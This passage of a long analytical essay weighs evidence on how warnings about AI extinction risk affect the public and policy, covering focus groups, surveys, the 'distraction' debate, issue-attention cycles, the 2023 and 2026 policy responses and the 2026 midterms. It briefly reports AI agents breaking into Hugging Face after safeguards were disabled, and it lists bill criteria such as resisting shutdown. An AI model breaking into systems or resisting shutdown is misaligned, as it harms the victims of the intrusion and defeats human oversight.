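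Some campaigners now supply the missing step by proposing actions in the message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August that heard a script about AI risk. The script ended with specific measures, such as government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives accepted these more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

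There is very little evidence on whether AI warnings make people feel hopeless. Neither the American message test nor the Harvard survey measured this. In Seismic's survey, 57% of students felt daunted by the future, but that doesn't show that warnings were the cause. The closest evidence is a climate study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most. But none of the interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that funded the planting of real trees. If AI is similar, frightening posts will spread well without producing many volunteers.

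### Saying it plainly to officials

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that people who work on AI policy undermine their warnings by toning them down, because listeners take their cue from the speaker. He says an official will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if an adviser seems ashamed of it, but is more likely to take it seriously if the adviser calls it a serious threat that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies also recognise. He wants people to state the danger plainly, but doesn't defend rudeness or false certainty.

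His best story is about a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim any of them made was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. In reply, the official expressed worry about superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", possibly starting within three years.

Soares also points to the reception of his book. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one was too busy. But famous people rarely answered their emails, most elected officials declined to comment, and at that point no member of Congress who liked the book in private would say so in public. Soares admits that this evidence is filtered "in some ways". These are anecdotes from someone with a book to promote, and they can't show how the same people would have reacted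 to a milder pitch.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, the Californian bill that OpenAI opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who helped draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had taken it for ordinary technology regulation because it asked for annual safety reports, which is an odd response to a danger that might kill everyone. He accepts that the veto is consistent with both theories. The friend later found the book's endorsements surprising, but still wasn't sure a bolder bill would have worked in 2023.

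Someone who replied to the post agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it. The listener may then feel stupid, or decide that the speaker is an ideologue, and is less likely to raise an honest objection.

Soares could be right about officials even though warnings about extinction do badly with the public. An official at dinner has time to ask questions and may be able to act on the answers. The campaign group ControlAI has used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. That is better evidence than a dinner conversation, though again nobody knows how well a warning about jobs would have worked.

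### Who gives the warning

Appeals to authority work less reliably than Soares hopes. In the July focus groups, participants were told they should fear catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

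Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, and its summary gives neither scores nor the number of participants. It also replaced an argument from authority with an account of an event, so the comparison can't show whether another speaker would have done better. To find that out, researchers would have to keep the words the same and change only the speaker.

The argument from expert opinion also did worst in AI Impacts' poll. The text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the risk. One reader suggested that this number, rather than distrust, may have lowered participants' own estimates, which had averaged 24% at the start.

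Scientists are probably better messengers on AI risk than executives. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that Americans trust independent scientists on AI and don't trust chief executives. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the people trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers and independent technology journalists, but one in five respondents trusted nobody. People who tell a pollster that they trust scientists won't necessarily be persuaded by one, though. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s in which voters took their lead from respected people in their own communities. A local doctor or union official might therefore persuade some people whom an eminent scientist could not.

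### How long it lasts

The MaxDiff survey, the focus groups and the Harvard survey all measured immediate reactions. Evidence from other topics suggests that much of the effect would fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports on people who chatted in writing with AI systems or skilled human persuaders. When researchers contacted them again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk substantially, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In a study of charity donations, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

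None of those conversations used AI-risk messages, and people who keep seeing AI in the news may get reminders that charity donors don't. Still, a personal conversation with a skilled persuader is a stronger influence than a headline. If even that influence fades within months, a single round of publicity probably won't leave many people worried a year later.

### Persuaded and informed

A message can persuade people without teaching them much. AI Impacts tested eleven arguments, including a control that was only about AI contributing to music production, and readers rated the control third most compelling. It did less well at raising their estimates of the risk, but their ratings clearly weren't a good guide to whether an argument supported its conclusion.

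The effective messages can also mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories partly because of the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They acknowledge that Adam Raine's death may lead people to think such cases are more common than they are, and consider such stories useful "regardless of how common they may be". The Hugging Face story is true and close to what campaigners fear, but it made participants think of *The Terminator* and *2001*. Some may have concluded that a machine had turned on people, without knowing that engineers had switched off its usual safeguards.

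Campaigners have some reason to hope that explaining AI accurately won't lose them allies. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute found that adults who knew more about current AI were more likely to want strong regulation, while those who knew less relied more on the companies for guidance. But the institute is a campaign group, and people who already worry about AI may simply read more about it.

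Confusion may also matter less for policy than the quality-first side expects. In the July focus groups, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) likewise reports that support for oversight persisted when pollsters framed the question differently. If people back testing and incident reports for various reasons, campaigners can get that support without first explaining superintelligence.

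However, people can easily approve of a list of safety measures, and understanding may matter more when measures conflict. Some conservative men in the focus groups worried that American rules would not restrain China. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement, but anyone who thinks such an agreement is impossible could take the same warning as a reason to race.

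## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The distraction hypothesis combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that people have only so much worry, so someone who starts to fear extinction will care less about biased hiring software or faked videos. The other is that lawmakers, funders and editors have limited time and money, so spending more on extinction leaves less for present harms. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, since lawmakers can neglect a problem that voters still worry about.

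The complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present harms is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews from 2022, a humanities scholar said that vivid books had made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this didn't make it the greatest risk. The complaint became a standard objection in June 2023, when an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

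People who call talk of extinction a "distraction" assume that present harms deserve the attention more. If AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade, most people would want lawmakers to drop some other work to deal with it. So part of the disagreement is about how big the risks are, which evidence about attention can't settle.

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.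 ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so they had participants in the second experiment rate likelihood and impact separately. The 4,800 participants in the third experiment rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating. The P values are adjusted because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

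| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
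| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The catastrophe headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, and they mostly didn't make present harms seem smaller. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just missed the usual threshold for significance. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. The fall was probably noise, though the experiments differed in that people in the second rated one statement of each kind and people in the third rated all of them.

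Across all the groups in the third experiment, people considered AI more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and considered those harms more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which would be odd if they were picturing human extinction. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, praised the paper and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

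These experiments can't show what months of coverage would do. Hoes and Gilardi asked everyone about present harms, which brought those harms to mind, but newspaper readers get no such prompt. CU Boulder describes a study in which briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening, while a risk they weren't attending to seemed less dangerous. Someone who reads about extinction for months and never sees a story about biased software could lose interest in biased software without deciding that it matters less.

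The three ratings also didn't make people choose between the dangers. A person can call both serious and still write to a senator about only one. Hoes was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

### A finite pool of worry

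Psychologists were debating whether people have a limited capacity for worry long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Elke Weber used it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. She proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying about a new threat makes them worry less about old ones. The 2008 recession seemed to fit this account, because more people then doubted that climate change was real or serious.

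The pandemic was a much harder test. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 Britons in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people's view of how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. The fourth, about the danger to the respondent's own family, fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Asked about the future of the world, 55% called climate change the bigger threat and 33% chose COVID-19. Yet people talked about climate change much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

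Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Weber was one of the researchers, and the study is some of the best evidence against her own idea. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

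Climate change may be a poor guide to AI. It had been in the news for decades by 2020, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Worry about biased hiring software is newer and might be easier to displace. But bias and extinction both involve AI, unlike a pandemic and climate change, so fear of one could easily spread to the other. There was a hint of this in the first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

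The difference between worry and attention matters for policy because politicians notice what people talk about more readily than what they privately worry about. If people talk mostly about extinction, present harms could drop off the political agenda even though people still care about them.

### The critics' case

Most critics are concerned with how talk of extinction affects institutions. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that institutions, like people, have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. A senator whose colleagues all ask about superintelligence will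 probably prepare a question about it too.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports a House of Lords view that fears of extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. But it argues that even the usual list of immediate harms neglects poorer countries. As an example, it points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that took place before language models existed.

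An essay in Arc Digital revived the argument in autumn 2026, after Coxon's resignation. It accepted that existential risk deserves some attention, but argued that governments already have proven ways to deal with disruptive technology, and that apocalyptic fantasies can be "a useful distraction" for anyone who opposes using those methods.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In their reconstruction, such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies steer that debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present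 harms. They thought most of these links were weak. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of doom. They concluded that the argument was "largely unsupported", while accepting that some distraction was possible. Uuk was not a neutral judge, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

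Their evidence about politicians shows what became law better than it shows how politicians spent their time. They point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks from large models. But legislators had already spent months on SB 1047 by then, which is what the critics are complaining about.

### Counting hearings, reports and grants

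Extinction does not seem to dominate the policy agenda in US states. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 US state AI committees that had published one. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of them, and unequal performance across groups of people in 50%. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, a risk that appears in 48% of the academic papers the researchers used for comparison. Environmental harm appeared in only 16% of the reports, but attention to rogue AI is unlikely to be the reason, since none of the reports discussed it.

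The promised benefits of AI competed more strongly for the committees' attention than extinction did. On a measure of how deeply the committees engaged with each subject, the benefits of AI in government services scored 83% of the possible points and the risks scored 58%. For agriculture, the reports listed benefits but no risks. Of the 35 outsiders who advised New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry.

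The US Senate looks similar. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Two were devoted to present problems, one to journalism and one to election deepfakes. Leach does think the hearings sidelined existing harms, but she blames hopes of enormous benefits, a belief that AI is inevitable, and a sense that American values depend on American companies. Senators repeated the industry's talk of curing cancer but dropped its caveats. The same beliefs also worked against people warning of extinction. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said a pause wasn't going to happen because the industry was in a gold rush. Leach looked for themes and didn't measure the time spent on each, so her study doesn't show what share of the hearings was about extinction.

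In the 27-country news sample described earlier, Allaham and colleagues found privacy in 13.6% of articles on AI harms and discrimination in 13.0%, each nearly twice the share for existential risk. The environment appeared in only 1.86%. That supports the critics a little, since the message about environmental harm moved British readers most in Social Change Lab's trial. But the figures pool nearly three years of coverage, so they can't show whether the share for any present harm fell after the warnings of spring 2023.

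Funding for work on present harms does not seem to have fallen. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. Google searches for "AI ethics" also rose after the 2023 warnings. The warnings could still have drawn attention and money away from present harms. ChatGPT had increased interest in all AI topics, so funding for this work could grow every year and still be smaller than it would have been without the warnings.

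The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that climate summits likewise concentrate on warming and leave habitat loss to others. This defence is reasonable if those other bodies have comparable influence, but not if prime ministers attend only the summit.

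A proper test would count hearing hours, bills and grants for each kind of risk in every year since 2020, then check whether each kind's share changed after spring 2023 and again after September 2026. Most of the existing evidence covers only single points in time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

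### Where the remedies match and where they don't

Many people who fear extinction reply that concern about either extinction or present harms helps with both, mainly because the same remedies work for both. An article in TIME makes this case for independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch an AI system that was escaping human control or copying itself. Legal liability could work similarly, since a company that has to pay for any damage its model does has a reason to check for both discrimination and break-ins.

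*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms may also make a later catastrophe more likely. For instance, a country whose citizens can no longer agree on basic facts would struggle to respond to an engineered pandemic. Richards and his co-authors, who think the extinction scenario is an illusion, also expect work on present problems to reduce long-term risks. People on both sides could therefore support the same bill for different reasons. Narayanan thinks this has already happened with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, where the two camps helped each other even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

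Some people who fear extinction complain that talk of present harms crowds out their own concern. They say the Trump administration came to dislike the word "safety" because it associated the word with AI ethics.

Remedies meant to address both present harms and extinction risk also overlap less than they seem to. An auditor checking for bias compares a hiring tool's decisions across groups of applicants, while an auditor checking for loss of control tests whether a frontier model deceives the people supervising it. These jobs require different skills and usually involve different systems, so a legislature that pays for "AI audits" still has to decide how many of each kind to fund. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data. That could make a chatbot fairer, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to keep a superintelligence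 under control.

Rules that apply only to the largest models have the opposite weakness. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised systems that might prove just as disruptive. A program that screens job applicants or tenants can do a lot of harm even if it is far from the frontier. A pause on frontier training would likewise not change any biased system already in use, although it might please people who object to new data centres.

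Sometimes a remedy for one danger makes the other worse. Many people who worry about corporate power want companies to release their models openly, so that outsiders can inspect them and a few firms don't control the technology. For people who fear losing control of AI, open release is one of the worst things a company could do with a dangerous model, because no one can recall it after people have downloaded it.

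## How public concern reaches lawmakers

Most Republicans interviewed in the November 2026 exit polls didn't want a data centre in their area, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). President Trump had backed the building boom throughout. A Republican in Congress could reasonably conclude that his voters disliked data centres but that this would lose him very few votes. If an issue worries people but isn't a priority for them, politicians can express sympathy without acting on it.

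Politicians who take an interest in AI still need a proposal to vote on. The US Senate spent a lot of time on AI in 2023. Altman testified in May, and Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners that autumn. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a "roadmap" in which they left nearly all the lawmaking to committees. They also asked for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation, which became the roadmap's best-known figure.

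A proposal also needs votes. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing advanced AI in September 2023, but it never became law. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. A federal bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Opponents only have to stop it at one of these steps, which is why, as NDTV Profit reports, political donors find it easier to block or dilute a law than to pass one.

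All of this can take years, and public interest may not last that long.

### Why demand for action fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" that he thought most domestic problems go through. At first only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become eager to solve the problem quickly. When they later realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices, they get discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another problem. In the last stage the public takes only occasional interest in the issue, but the agencies and programmes that politicians set up during the period of enthusiasm usually survive and often still achieve something.

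Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this path if most people weren't suffering from it, it came from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and it wasn't exciting enough to hold an audience. The risk of extinction from AI meets the first two conditions but fits the third badly, because stories about escaped AI agents are exciting. Data centres don't fit the first condition so well, because they can raise electricity bills for everyone on the same grid.

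The political scientist Christopher Wlezien offered a different explanation in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). He argued that people ask for more of a policy when they have less than they want, and stop asking once they have enough. He wrote this as R = P* − P, where P* is the amount people want, P is the amount government supplies, and R is how much more they ask for. Suppose the public wants AI regulation at level 6 on an invented scale from 0 to 10, and the current level is 2, so demand for more is 4. A law that raises regulation to 5 cuts demand to 1, though nobody has become less worried. If an incident then makes people want 8, demand rises to 3.

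Wlezien tested the idea using American surveys about public spending. When defence appropriations rose, public support for further increases fell, and he found a similar pattern for a group of social programmes.

Polls would show the same fall in demand whether people had given up on an unsolved problem, as Downs argues, or had got what they asked for, as Wlezien argues. One way to distinguish the two is to check whether government did something before demand fell. This isn't foolproof, because voters can only react to policy they notice, and a measure that sounds strong but does little might satisfy them for some time.

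### The wave of 2023 and its ebb

Governments reacted to the warnings of 2023 within months. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an AI safety summit in June and held it at Bletchley Park in November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that made developers report very large training runs (more than 10^26 computing operations) and share the results of their safety tests.

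Voters had little to do with this. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023 and announced the summit two weeks later. The one-sentence extinction statement appeared between those dates. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him more to worry about. The film is a crude message about AI risk, though Biden had also seen faked images of himself and heard cloned voices. Those who think more attention helps whatever the message can fairly count this as a success for publicity. But the publicity influenced a few dozen powerful people directly, so it doesn't show that a frightened electorate can produce a law.

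The policies didn't last. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The next month, at a Paris summit that its French hosts had named for "action" instead of safety, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in July the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

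Downs's third stage partly fits what happened, since by 2025 politicians were talking much more about how safety rules might slow growth and hurt their countries in the contest with China. The thermostat fits a little too. In Gallup and Bentley's surveys, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2024, after governments had acted. But I doubt many Americans had heard of Biden's order, and Pew's measure of concern hardly changed from 2023 to 2025. If concern stayed level while the federal government reversed its policy, a drop in concern can't have caused the reversal. A simpler explanation is that the country elected a different president, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

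The outcome after public attention faded was roughly what Downs would have predicted. The British institute kept working under its new name, as did its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The reporting rules disappeared because they rested on a presidential order, which a later president can cancel with a signature. Campaigners who expect interest to fade therefore have good reason to use a burst of attention to seek a statute or a staffed office, even a modest one, before asking for anything more ambitious.

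On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Republican leaders had put into a large budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). We wouldn't expect that vote if interest were simply fading. Many of the ban's opponents cared about children's safety or states' rights, and they could vote the same way without agreeing about superintelligence.

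### Going straight to lawmakers

If a few powerful people matter more than a large audience, campaigners might do better to talk to lawmakers in person. The best-known example is ControlAI, which won over more than 100 British parliamentarians. Leticia García, who did much of the early work, described it in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She briefed more than 70 politicians between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third were MPs, about a third were members of the House of Lords, and the rest were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

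This method suits the quality-first view. An adviser who has half an hour with an MP can notice a misunderstanding and correct it, which nobody can do for a television audience. The method also partly avoids the problem of salience, because a lawmaker can decide that a risk is serious even if no voter has mentioned it.

Signing commits a lawmaker to little, though. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government hadn't introduced a bill. British governments largely control the parliamentary timetable, so 100 sympathetic members can embarrass ministers but can't pass a law without them. Mass attention becomes useful again when a minister has to choose between several worthy bills, because the minister is likely to consider which one voters will notice.

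The two methods may work best together. An MP who has just read about AI agents breaking into a company is probably more willing to accept a briefing. Researchers could test the effect of briefings alone by counting how often lawmakers mention superintelligence or extinction in debates before and after a briefing, and comparing them with similar lawmakers who are still waiting for one. A plain word count no longer works in Washington, because federal documents now use "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

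### The proposals of autumn 2026

In 2026, unlike in 2023, lawmakers had a specific proposal to consider soon after the warnings. Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation, and several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In addition to the ban, the pause and the new federal department, the bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that courts could force an offending company to dissolve, and that the United States would have to seek international agreements to stop others from building superintelligence.

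It is less clear what the bill would ban. The Los Angeles Times describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary, quoted by MeriTalk, requires only that a system "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Some existing models may come close to meeting these criteria. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without permission, and Amodei says AI already helps to build its successors. Whether the ban would cover such models depends largely on whether a system has to meet one of the criteria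 or all of them. Voters who support a ban on future systems might not expect it to cover products already on sale.

The bill had almost no chance in a Republican Congress. Casar, one of its sponsors, wanted it to be a priority if Democrats won in November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Other lawmakers were asking for much less. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties had urged their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, citing the escaped agents, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports.

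The White House chose a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

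Wlezien's model suggests that such an agreement could reduce public demand for regulation even if the companies ignored it. Voters who hear that the president and six AI companies have signed an accord may assume that someone is dealing with the problem. Testing this would have required a poll that asked the same question about regulation just before and just after 29 September. The signatures don't reveal the companies' motives, since a company might sign an accord like this because it sincerely wants an auditor or only because it wants to avoid a law.

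The states have passed most of the laws on AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national rulebook, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its count may be generous, since a high number supports its complaint about a patchwork of state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Colorado weakened its own law in May 2026 while the department and Musk's xAI were suing over it. The new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, although the trade association had asked him to veto it.

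Few of these laws address extinction. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December 2026 that states should keep control of issues like deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports that Fiefia had to withdraw his bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier in the year but plans to reintroduce it.

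California is an exception. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its author, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it in September 2025. This supports the view of Soares's friend that a weaker version of the first bill might have passed, although the extra year everyone had to think about it may also have helped.

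### What voters said in November

The midterms of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Brad Carson told Axios that the country had just witnessed "an AI earthquake" (Curi, 2026, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*). Carson had reason to play up the result, because he co-founded Public First, which had spent more than $63 million on the election.

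Whether the polls support him or contradict him depends on the question. Most of the figures in the table come from exit polls that the research firm SSRS ran for a group of American news organisations. The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* describes these polls. The last figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, discussed it in a webinar that Mills (2026) reported on in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

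| What voters said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of living was a crucial or major factor in their vote | nearly 90% | The Standard |
| AI will do society more harm than good | about 67% | NDTV Profit |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% | Crowell & Moring |
| AI was what drove their vote | 1% | Mills |

The 56% and the 1% are compatible because voters in the exit poll could call several things major factors, and evidently most did, whereas Buchanan's firm had them choose among the options, and AI came last. A CNN question about voters' top concern had a similar result. The economy got 39%, democracy 32%, immigration 14%, and health care, foreign policy and crime a combined 15%, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). Those shares add up to 100%, so either AI wasn't on the list or almost nobody picked it.

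For a politician, the 1% is probably the more useful number, since it comes closer to measuring whose votes would change. But it comes from a single firm, and 1% of voters can still decide a close race if they all lean the same way. Sources also differ on what the 56% covers. Crowell & Moring's lawyers and Lau and colleagues describe the question as covering "AI and data centers", while Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers* gives the same percentage for data centres alone. Under either description, someone who was angry about their electricity bill and had never heard of superintelligence could have said yes.

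Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side against development won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them, so some reports are slightly inaccurate in saying that voters passed more than 40 restrictions. The side against development lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Some margins were very wide. In one township in Cumberland County, New Jersey, 87% voted against data centres, and a county in Maine approved a 180-day moratorium by 76% to 24%.

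Forty out of 41 is impressive, but these places weren't a random sample. Measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned at the same webinar against treating the results as a national mandate, because other parts of the country want the investment.

### Win rates and influence

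Each side of the industry's argument about regulation had a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic and money from Amodei and other AI safety advocates, supports stricter rules. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates (59%) won. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules that override state laws. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published the count.

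Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that it was more influential, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without it. Two groups with no influence could have reported nearly the same rates as these two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 98% chance of winning before it spent any money, and the other eight each had a 50% chance. We would expect 40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5, or about 43, to win even if the money changed nobody's vote. If five of Public First's 17 candidates were just as safe and the other 12 each had a 40% chance, we would expect 5 × 0.98 + 12 × 0.4, or nearly ten, to win without its help.

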